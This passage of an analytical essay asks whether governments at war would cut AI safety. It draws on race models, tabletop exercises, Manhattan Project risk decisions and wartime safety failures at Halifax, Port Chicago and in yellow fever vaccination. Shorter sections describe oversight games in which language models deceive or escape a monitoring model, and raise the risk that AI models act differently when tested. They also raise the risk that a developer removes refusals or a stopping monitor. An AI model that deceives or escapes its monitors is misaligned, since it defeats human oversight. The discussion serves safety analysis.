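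In the model, the race surprisingly becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If the teams are fully hostile, the leader risks being overtaken if it chooses a safety level higher than its lead. For example, if it is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.3, the second team can overtake it by dropping its own safety below 0.1. The second team has reason to do so because it regards losing as no better than a disaster. The leader therefore chooses 0.2. Two teams' capabilities differ by a third on average, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds.

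These percentages depend on µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with shortcuts. When µ is higher, a team gains less by cutting safety and the risk falls. Nobody knows µ's real value, so the percentages are not forecasts for a war with China. The model also has each team choose only once, so it poorly describes a war in which both sides release new AI models every few months.

### Races in which the players can respond

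In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while the level of safety they need keeps rising, and a disaster hurts both. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* ignorance of capabilities is the safest condition.

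The two results probably differ because the teams choose only once, while the firms choose repeatedly. A team can use information about its rival only to decide how much safety to give up, but a firm can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not. Wartime secrecy would make this mutual restraint very difficult to maintain without some way to verify it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser equally, so it does not affect whether each player prefers to go first or second. Both race however large the catastrophe would be. In the simple rule, American officials who were certain that China would soon deploy an equally dangerous model could treat r as almost zero, because waiting would not spare Americans the disaster.

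That reasoning fails if China would have waited too. It also fails if both countries end up running dangerous models, because a second model adds another chance of escape. Officials therefore need to know whether their restraint would change what the enemy does, but they would have very little evidence about that during a war.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human players, who do not always behave as equilibrium models predict, and also found that competition drives risk-taking. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern by themselves. A government that overestimated its enemy might therefore act like a player who is behind, even while it was ahead. However, the players faced no real catastrophe,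 which may have made them bolder than a cabinet would be.

### What players did in simulated crises

Tabletop exercises more closely resemble real government decision-making because people argue over the choices in a room. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, players act as governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. After running 43 games over four years, the facilitators found that races tended to destabilize the simulated world and that players often negotiated international agreements that proved fragile.

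TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had raised the odds of China invading Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips. The players could have caused a war that would then have justified taking more risks. But the moderator supplied those odds, so the game is evidence of what the American team was willing to do, not of how China would respond.

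*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research organization, in which players advised the US president. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some identified ways to give the labs classified data. This looks more like a partnership than a takeover, perhaps because the company in the scenario wanted help.

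The players' positions closely matched the terms of the simple rule. Those who played down the threat to humanity wanted to accelerate American AI or hold back China's. Those who took the threat more seriously were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected a large advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

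*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated peacetime crisis that RAND and its partners ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France in 2026. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The officials had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. The government had also publicly funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. A wartime cabinet would face both problems if it had already built its military plans around one developer's model.

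Evidence from such games is weak. The players risk nothing, and the designers choose the crisis and many of the consequences. Intelligence Rising also aims to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so its designers have a reason to make racing go badly. Repeating a scenario with similar players mostly reveals more about that scenario. A larger RAND series, described in Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, included ten exercises with 119 participants, but it dealt with a pandemic from an AI-generated virus, not a war between great powers. Girven, who worked on that series, writes that the goal of RAND's exercises "is not prediction but preparedness." The exercises help identify arguments that real officials would probably have, but they cannot establish how often a government at war would cut safety or take over a company.

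### Armies also need AI that works

In the race model, safety only slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers must be safe in some respects for their AI to work in the real world. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise makes resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. Armies have practical reasons to agree, since a model that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, or that the enemy can steal or deceive, may help to lose the war. Unsafe factories have similarly reduced the output of countries at war.

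This can reverse the calculation. Suppose a ten-week head start would cut the chance of defeat by half a point, but the unfinished model has a one-in-ten chance of a serious failure in combat that would raise the chance of defeat by 6 points. The risk of failure adds an average of 0.6 of a point, so rushing the model makes defeat slightly more likely. A government that cared only about winning should then wait, even if it thought a catastrophe was impossible.

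Commanders might also want protection against loss of control once they had experienced it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on loss of control in which players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

But a commander, like Judge Katsas, may also count a refusal as a failure. The same demand for reliability that leads a developer to fix a targeting error could then lead it to remove the refusals, or the monitor that can stop a model mid-task, and so weaken a safeguard against loss of control.

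Armies also learn much more from combat about common faults than about rare ones. If a model misidentifies a vehicle once in a hundred flights, a force flying thousands of missions will notice within days. If the model has a one-in-4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe during the whole war, the army will almost certainly never see it happen. Officials could take each month without a catastrophe as evidence that the missing protections were unnecessary, but with a risk that small, they should expect such months whether or not they were right to accept it.

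## Risks accepted in the Manhattan Project

No army has yet had to decide whether to use an AI model that might cause a global catastrophe. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, faced a comparable choice during the Second World War, because for a time some of them thought a bomb might burn up the atmosphere. They also accepted smaller dangers to workers, people living nearby and hospital patients. Their letters, reports and memoirs usually show who knew about a danger, who accepted it, what anyone had calculated and who had no say.

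The project formally began in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command the next month, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). Until then, civilian scientists ran most of the work. One of them, the physicist Arthur Compton, headed the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago and had to make two of the gravest safety decisions that year.

### The fear of a burning atmosphere

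In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few theorists in Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air around it.

Atomic nuclei repel one another because they are positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires an extremely hot gas. An atomic bomb would make the air hotter than anything people had ever produced. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might then fuse and release energy that heated the nitrogen around them, keeping the reaction going until it had burned through the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

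Oppenheimer took the danger that a bomb could explode the air or the sea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to see Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that the two men agreed the question needed more work. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled the condition that nobody should ever make a bomb unless Oppenheimer's group firmly concluded that it could not cause such an explosion.

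Bethe had meanwhile done his own calculation. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and had soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos, and he and Teller reportedly wrote a secret paper on it in 1943. The fullest account available today is report LA-602, which Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished in August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test.

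Their argument resembles an explanation of why a damp log will not stay lit. A fire spreads only if burning produces heat faster than the heat escapes. In very hot air, fast electrons give off energy as X-rays, and air lets most of these X-rays through, so the energy leaves the burning region. The report compares the two rates in a "safety factor":

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second.

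The reaction can spread only if the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, falls below 1. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger when they calculated this ratio. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the most that the likeliest reaction could release. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

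Wiescher and Langanke estimate that a nuclear bomb heats air to a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times lower than that temperature. A bomb would also have to heat at least 1,000 cubic meters of air, because fast particles would escape from a smaller volume before they could heat more nitrogen. The report estimated that heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a ton of material, even if all the energy went into the air. In practice, at most about 1% of the energy would. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger burning region, the X-rays would collide with electrons and carry away even more energy, through a process that Compton had discovered.

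The report's ending is surprisingly cautious given these margins. It leaves open a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way, and warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might cause worldwide contamination. It calls more work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

That work came years after the first explosion. In the early 1950s, according to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily such nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young scientists who used it why the government wanted the data. Their measurements showed that fusion was less likely than was assumed in the 1946 report. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require water with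 about twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for this risk comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday magazine in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. He also said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

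There are good reasons to doubt that anyone used this limit in 1942. Buck wrote seventeen years later, and Compton's memoir had described a different test, a firm conclusion that the disaster could not happen. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. He also said Compton never saw his or Konopinski's calculations, although Bethe too was speaking decades later. Writers have since copied the number carelessly. Horgan gives it as one in three million, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which calls the story apocryphal, gives three in 100,000, ninety times as high.

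The 1946 report could not have produced such a number either, because a safety factor is a ratio of energies. A probability could come only from asking how likely the calculation was to be wrong:

chance of ignition = chance of a serious error × chance that the error hides a real danger.

If there was a 1% chance that the scientists had made a serious error, the chance that the error hid a real danger would have to be below 0.03% to meet Compton's limit. Nobody seems to have tried to estimate either probability.

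Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that an error was more likely than the physicists believed. He cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which Los Alamos scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. It exploded with three times that force because a form of lithium in its fuel, which they had treated as inert, reacted. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere and knew more about the physics. An error of that size would not have closed a gap of tens of thousands in temperature, so Bethe's confidence still looks justified. But Castle Bravo shows that experts can overlook a whole reaction, and according to the 1946 report, its analysis might have missed a way for the air to burn.

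The survival of the atmosphere is poor evidence that the scientists judged the risk well, because nobody would be alive to consider the question if they had been wrong.

Ord mainly criticizes how the scientists checked their work. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He thinks the project should have had a second team analyze the problem independently and a "red team" make the best case against going ahead. Both could have worked in secret. He also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else.

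It is less clear how far up the government the question went. Serber later recalled that a document sent to Washington had mentioned the worry, and that officials kept asking about it. But no known record shows anyone asking President Roosevelt or President Truman to accept the risk. In Germany, a similar worry apparently reached the head of government. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into "a glowing star." But Germany gave up on a bomb mostly for practical reasons, so its decision does not show a government choosing safety over victory.

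By July 1945 most of the scientists had stopped worrying that an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Shortly before the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Groves was displeased at first, but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves. James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project from Washington, wrote that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted much longer than he had expected.

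The government continued to take such risks in peacetime. Before the underwater test at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman warned in a letter that the explosion might set off a reaction in the sea. He called the argument for taking even a slight risk of such a disaster "exceedingly weak," though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. The letter reached Groves, and the test went ahead.

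### A reactor under a football stadium

Compton made his other major decision in November 1942. His laboratory was about to build the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite blocks and uranium, and had chosen a site in the Argonne Forest, about 20 miles outside Chicago. A labor dispute delayed construction there. Fermi, who led the reactor work, told Compton he could safely build the pile in a court under the stands of the university's disused football stadium, in a city of more than three million people.

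Compton agreed without asking Robert Hutchins, the university's president and the one person with the authority to say no. He explained in his memoir that Hutchins could not judge the physics and, with the university's welfare in mind, would have had to refuse, and that this answer "would have been wrong." Compton did tell Groves and Conant. By later accounts, Conant turned pale and Groves telephoned to ask whether the Argonne building could be ready sooner, but neither stopped the work. Nobody asked the city or the people who lived around the stadium.

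Fermi had a strong case that the pile was safe. Fewer than 1% of the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction appear late, some by almost a minute. These late neutrons make the power rise over minutes instead of fractions of a second when the reaction is just above the point where it sustains itself, so people have time to respond. On 2 December 1942, the pile's output was doubling about every two minutes when Fermi shut it down at half a watt. Another twenty minutes at that rate would have brought it to only about 500 watts.

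The team had also measured the neutrons as it added each layer of the pile, which let Fermi predict almost exactly when the reaction would start. Rods of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, could stop the reaction, and three men stood above the pile ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. The pile had no radiation shield and no cooling system, so Fermi's group kept the power very low. Early in 1943 the group took the pile apart and rebuilt it at Argonne.

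The two decisions of 1942 differed in how fully the danger could be tested beforehand. Fermi could bring his reactor toward a chain reaction in small steps and stop if a measurement surprised him. The only full test of whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was to explode one.

### Experiments by hand

Los Alamos had to find out how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, and the quickest way was to bring pieces together until a reaction nearly started. Otto Frisch proposed, and the laboratory's leaders approved, an experiment in which a slug of uranium compound fell through a hole in a larger block. For a few thousandths of a second, the combined uranium was enough for a runaway reaction. Richard Feynman compared this to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon. Frisch's team had calculated how fast the slug would have to fall. The people in the room understood the danger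 and would have been its main victims.

Two men died in experiments of this sort, both after the fighting had ended. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto an assembly around a plutonium core while working alone at night, against the laboratory's safety rules. He died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver blade to hold apart two halves of a shell around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then ended hand assembly and ran such experiments by remote control. War may explain why scientists started working this way, but they continued for nine months after it ended because they were used to it.

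### Fallout from the first test

The people who lived near the Trinity site did not know of any danger. In the spring of 1945 two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, calculated that the explosion could drop dangerous radioactive dust far downwind. Hirschfelder later said few of their colleagues believed them. The two doctors responsible for radiation safety, Louis Hempelmann at Los Alamos and the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, accepted the warning and pressed for an evacuation plan.

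Groves worried that an evacuation would give away the secret. When a doctor brought him the evacuation plan, Groves reportedly asked whether the doctor was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. He eventually stationed about 160 soldiers with vehicles nearby and warned the governor of New Mexico that martial law might be necessary. But he evacuated no one in advance, and his staff prepared a false story about an exploding ammunition dump.

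The timing added to the risk. The project's chief meteorologist expected thunderstorms around 16 July and would have preferred a date a few days later, since rain could have brought down the dust in dangerous amounts. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* explains that Groves did not want to wait because Truman was about to open talks with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, and a postponement would have left Truman there without knowing whether he had a working bomb. Groves delayed the explosion by about an hour and a half because of a storm, but not by a day. He overrode the forecast to meet a diplomatic deadline on which no battle depended.

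After the explosion, teams with radiation meters followed the cloud by car. About 20 miles to the northeast, they found levels likely to make a person seriously ill. They thought nobody lived there, but soon discovered a ranch family close by. Warren and his colleagues judged that the family's total dose would stay below the level they had set for evacuation, and left them there without telling them about the fallout. Many ranchers in the region drank rainwater that ran off their roofs, but the monitoring teams did not test it.

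Five days later Warren wrote to Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding any similar test at least 150 miles from any inhabitants. Studies decades later estimated that the fallout probably caused several hundred cancers. Congress made New Mexico's residents eligible for compensation in 2025.

### The plutonium injections

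In August 1944 a chemist at Los Alamos accidentally got plutonium in his mouth, and Hempelmann realized that he could not tell how much had stayed in the man's body. Doctors could measure plutonium in urine but did not know what fraction of the plutonium in the body a person excretes. Oppenheimer approved research to find out. He wrote that it might involve human experiments and that he preferred that other institutions carry them out.

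On 10 April 1945 doctors at Oak Ridge injected plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized with broken bones after a car accident. Over the next two years, project doctors injected 17 more patients in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco, one of them a four-year-old boy. They had calculated doses they thought too small to cause immediate harm, but knew little about the long-term effects. In 1995 a presidential advisory committee found evidence of any consent for only one of the 18 patients, and judged that consent inadequate.

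The injections show that people can break one safety rule to serve another. The doctors wanted the data to protect plutonium workers, and the results helped set exposure limits. But the patients gained nothing from the injections, and secrecy gave the doctors a reason not to explain what they were injecting.

Wartime urgency explains little of this either, since only three of the injections took place before Japan surrendered. When the new Atomic Energy Commission discussed releasing documents on human experiments in 1947, an official ordered his staff to keep secret any that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

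### What held at Hanford

The project also kept some safeguards that cost a great deal of money. Groves first planned to build the large plutonium reactors at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project already owned land. But Knoxville, with more than 100,000 people, was only about 20 miles away, and an accident could also have wrecked the nearby uranium plants. In December 1942 Groves, the Chicago scientists and DuPont, the chemical company that would build the reactors, agreed that a new site had to have no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the dangerous area and no main road or railroad within 10 miles.

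Groves chose Hanford, in the desert of eastern Washington, and the Army evicted about 1,500 residents. The remote site protected the project as well as the public, because an accident at a plant near Knoxville would have stopped production and exposed the secret. The rules on operating the plant were weaker than those on where to put it. In 1945, to get plutonium faster, operators let used fuel cool for less time before dissolving it. Most of the radioactive iodine Hanford ever released escaped that year, and the people downwind did not find out until 1986.

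DuPont's engineers defended another margin, the reactor's spare tubes. The Chicago physicists had designed it with about 1,500 tubes for uranium. The engineers insisted on room for 2,004, although some of the physicists thought this wasted time and money. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, it ran for a few hours and then faded out. Fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons, a problem nobody had foreseen. Engineers overcame it by filling the extra tubes, which may have saved months, and the reactor reached full power early in 1945.

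DuPont could insist because Groves had few other companies to turn to. It was also reluctant to take the job, because critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War and its directors feared an accident they could not insure against. It accepted for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and obtained a government promise to cover its losses, of a kind that Public Law 85-804 still allows. The indemnity protected DuPont's shareholders but not the people who lived near the plant. DuPont kept adding safety margins even after the government took on the financial risk, when it no longer needed them for its own protection.

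### A race against a bomb that Germany was not building

The main justification for these risks was the fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. Albert Einstein had signed a letter warning Roosevelt of the danger in 1939, and many of the project's scientists were refugees who knew how good German physics was. German officials had decided against a large bomb program by the summer of 1942, about when the Manhattan Project formally began, but the Americans had no way of knowing this and it would have been reckless to assume it.

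By late 1944 the United States had good evidence that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. In November an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg, where its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, drew that conclusion from the papers of a leading German physicist. In April 1945 the mission found the most advanced German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction. British intelligence had doubted the German program even earlier. Groves knew all of this, but few of the scientists at Los Alamos did.

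The work went on because the project had acquired other purposes. Its overseers had discussed using the bomb on the Japanese fleet as early as May 1943, and by 1945 Americans were dying in large numbers in the Pacific. Officials also thought about future relations with the Soviet Union. The money already spent was another reason to continue. According to Ord, the government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its bomb program as in the first three. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the home-front economy, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed, Congress would investigate it relentlessly. Oppenheimer later testified that the scientists had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered in May.

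Ending the war with Japan sooner was a serious reason to continue, but it could not justify the same risks, because Japan had no prospect of an atomic bomb and was already losing. By the simple decision rule, leaders who thought defeat much less likely or much less terrible should have accepted less danger from the project. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered the risks on that basis before the Trinity test.

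Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished. He had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. In a 1985 essay, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When his chief, James Chadwick, told him late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

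Groves's remark is known only from Rotblat's recollection, but nobody disputes that Rotblat left the project. He thought most of his colleagues had stayed because they were curious about the science or wanted to put off the moral questions until the war with Japan was over. Others feared for their careers. His departure did not slow the work, and because he kept silent, he influenced no one else. In July 1945, scientists in Chicago led by Leo Szilard petitioned Truman to consider the danger of an arms race before using the bomb. Groves held the petition back, and Truman probably never saw it.

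### How far the comparison with AI goes

Manhattan Project physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would set the air on fire, but no comparable theory predicts when people would lose control of an AI system. The physicists knew how hot gases lose energy, and where they lacked data on nitrogen, they could assume the worst and still get a reassuring answer.

Engels and colleagues want to fill this gap with a "Compton constant," the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They estimated something like it from four games in which one language model tries to deceive another or escape from it. In one, a model hides a malicious function in a computer program and a second model tries to find it. From the results, they predicted how often weaker models could oversee one rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, a difference at which the weaker player would expect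 to win about one game in eleven. Intermediate models could help, each supervising the next. The predicted success rate for oversight was 51.7% in debate but only 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company.

These numbers are far from a safety factor. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The estimate also depends heavily on which game is considered most realistic. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, a co-author, urged companies to make such calculations before releasing very powerful systems, and that his own had given a 90% probability of an existential threat. Engels and colleagues note that Dario Amodei has put the risk at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers it negligible. Even Amodei's lower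 figure is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

Without a theory, officials could either approve or reject a model. If they applied the condition in Compton's memoir, they would never approve a model like the one in the earlier example, whose protections are ten weeks from completion, because no engineer could firmly conclude that it was safe. But Compton set that condition when the bomb was still an idea, and physicists met it quickly. A wartime government that already had a working model would be more likely to ask engineers for proof that it was dangerous than for proof that it was safe.

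AI developers can approach some dangers in steps, as Fermi did with his pile. They can test a model at each stage of training and keep it on an isolated network. But an AI model, unlike uranium, might behave differently when it is being tested. Developers also have to take the risk repeatedly. If each new system carried a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of staying in control would fall below one half by the 69th system, according to the formula that Engels and colleagues give.

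Groves commanded a single state project, so he could impose one siting rule on everyone and keep every disagreement secret, whereas American AI companies are private and compete with one another. Before a war, at least, their employees can speak publicly and outsiders can test their models, neither of which was possible at Los Alamos. But the Pentagon can turn to another developer if one refuses, while Groves had no alternative to DuPont.

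Ord, who wrote his study partly with AI in mind, warned against using the bomb's history as a direct guide to AI. He noted, among other differences, that the world was not on the brink of total war and that AI was not a weapon. A great-power war would remove the first difference and probably much of the second. The government would also depend on its AI experts as it once depended on the bomb's physicists. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* notes that Washington approved the project mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, and that it trusted the scientists' physics completely but spied on them because it doubted their loyalty.

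The Manhattan Project had no rule like Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model while the company has a clear lead. Such a rule would have required Groves to stop and reconsider after evidence found in Strasbourg in 1944 showed that the German bomb program had stalled. But most of the project's scientists did not have the evidence that Groves had. In a war with China, an AI developer would likewise depend on the government to tell it that the Chinese program had stalled, and the government might prefer that the developer keep working.

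## Workplace, transport and medical safety rules in the world wars: which gave way and which held

The Manhattan Project's leaders faced dangers so new that few rules covered them. Most people who worked in the world wars faced older dangers, such as falls, poisons and exploding cargo, which existing rules covered. War affected some of these rules more than others. In 1944 sailors at Port Chicago, California, were loading bombs in ways the Coast Guard prohibited, while private American shipyards cut their injury rate by a quarter.

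### Halifax, 1917

Before the First World War, ships with dangerous cargo could not enter the harbor at Halifax, Nova Scotia. The naval authorities relaxed this rule during the war because German submarines might sink a munitions ship waiting outside. Halifax had also become a gathering point for convoys to Europe. Munitions ships then sailed past the city through a strait called the Narrows and waited in Bedford Basin for their escorts.

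The change protected the ships but moved the danger to the city. Nobody replaced the old rule, and WorldHistory.us' *The SS Mont Blanc Explosion in Halifax Harbor* notes that the port's traffic regulations had no procedure for munitions ships. The Canadian navy was also poorly prepared to manage a busy wartime port because it had entered the war with only 350 trained sailors, according to HMHPS's *Historical Paper No 4*.

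On 5 December 1917 an examining officer boarded the French ship *Mont-Blanc*, found that it carried almost nothing but explosives, and reported this to his chief, Frederick Wyatt. No rule required Wyatt to clear the Narrows for it. The next morning the *Mont-Blanc* collided there with the *Imo*, an outbound Norwegian ship, and caught fire. The crew rowed for shore, while people in Halifax came to their windows to watch. The ship exploded 20 minutes after the collision, killing more than 1,800 people, according to HISTORY.com's *The Great Halifax Explosion* (2010).

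Wyatt told the official inquiry that harbor pilots had stopped reliably reporting departures and that he had warned his superiors. It also questioned the role of Captain Edward Martin, who was responsible for the port's naval defense but was in England at the time (Canadian War Museum's *The Halifax Explosion*). The inquiry blamed Wyatt and the *Mont-Blanc*'s captain and pilot. Prosecutors charged all three with manslaughter, but none was convicted. The authorities then tightened control over munitions ships in the harbor.

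### Port Chicago, 1944

The US Navy opened its ammunition pier at Port Chicago, northeast of San Francisco, in November 1942. Black sailors under white officers moved bombs, shells and depth charges from railway cars into ships, day and night. A court of inquiry found that the first officers had begun with no experience of explosives and had learned by loading ships at the Navy's nearby Mare Island depot before they started work at Port Chicago (*Finding of Facts, Opinion and Recommendations*, Navy Department Library).

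The Coast Guard published regulations for loading explosives in October 1943. Port Chicago's instructions were to follow the parts on separating and stowing explosives in detail, but the rest only "in principle." Loaders rolled depth charges, hoisted them in nets, sometimes left out the protective mat and wore shoes with exposed nails. The court found that these violations were deliberate, either because the loaders could not comply and still get the cargo aboard or because their officers thought another method was safer.

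The Coast Guard also provided teams that could stop the loading until someone corrected an unsafe practice. Captain Nelson Goss, whose command included Port Chicago, declined such a team in writing. He wanted crews to load 10 tons per hatch per hour, a rate that most of their immediate officers considered too high. The station posted each crew's tonnage, and junior officers bet on their own men. The sailors averaged 8.2 tons, and professional dockworkers at Mare Island averaged 8.7. The pier did not have enough ships to keep it fully busy, although faster loading still got each ship to sea sooner.

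On the night of 17 July 1944, explosions destroyed the pier and two cargo ships, killed 320 people and injured 390. Everyone close enough to see the cause died. The court thought the first detonation probably came from an incendiary bomb cluster or a Mark 47 depth bomb. The loading list in the Navy Department Library's *Factual Detail Prior to Explosion* shows that sailors were hoisting Mark 47s in a wire net that night. The Coast Guard's regulations prohibited this practice, though the list does not prove that the net caused the explosion.

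A Navy admiral had convened the court, and three Navy captains sat on it (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Port Chicago Lessons Learned*). They found nobody at fault. They concluded that the violations had not increased the danger and that full compliance would have made a reasonable loading rate impossible (Navy Department Library, *Opinion*). They said a regulation that people cannot follow should be changed "rather than ignored." They also denied that posting the tonnages had made loading more hazardous, yet they recommended that loading should "never be a matter of competition" (Navy Department Library). They asked for a loading manual and surprise inspections, but wanted commanders to keep the right to decline the Coast Guard's team.

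The Navy's historians later judged the station more harshly. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Port Chicago Naval Magazine Explosion* says that growing operational demands "invariably" led the command to override basic safety procedures. It adds that the Navy carried out most of the court's recommendations before the war ended. According to EBSCO's *Port Chicago naval magazine explosion*, 258 of the surviving loaders refused to return to the work. A court-martial convicted 50 of them of mutiny. The Navy exonerated the men in 2024.

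### The yellow fever vaccine, 1942

No written rule kept human blood serum out of vaccines in 1942, but doctors had reason to be careful with it. *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* describes an outbreak of jaundice in 1885 among people given a smallpox vaccine made from human lymph, and several later outbreaks among people vaccinated against yellow fever. Scientists from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, had already stopped using serum in the yellow fever vaccine they made in Brazil. The foundation's New York laboratory, which supplied the US Army, kept using serum to stabilize the vaccine.

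The Army wanted the vaccine quickly because it was about to send troops to the tropics and because officers feared that Japan might use yellow fever as a weapon. *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* notes that the Japanese army did not have the virus. Like the scientists who built the atomic bomb, the Army was hurrying partly because of a threat that did not exist.

Some of the serum came from a donor infected with hepatitis B. Soldiers developed jaundice 14 to 15 weeks after vaccination, by which time the Army had vaccinated many others. The same history of yellow fever reports nearly 27,000 hepatitis cases among American and British troops, while *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* reports 50,000 cases among Americans and probably another 280,000 unnoticed infections. The Army counted about 60 deaths in the first half of 1942.

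A later study supports the idea that most infections caused no symptoms. About 40 years after the outbreak, researchers tested 171 men who had received a vaccine containing serum but had never developed jaundice. According to *Aspects on the history of transmission and favor of distribution of viruses*, 76% showed signs of a past hepatitis B infection, compared with 13% of men who had received a serum-free vaccine.

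In April 1942, soon after doctors recognized the problem, the Army stopped using the vaccine and switched to one that a government laboratory in Montana made without serum. The switch did not slow the vaccination program for long, so the Army could probably have had the safer vaccine from the start if someone had insisted on it a few months earlier.

### Shipyards and munitions plants

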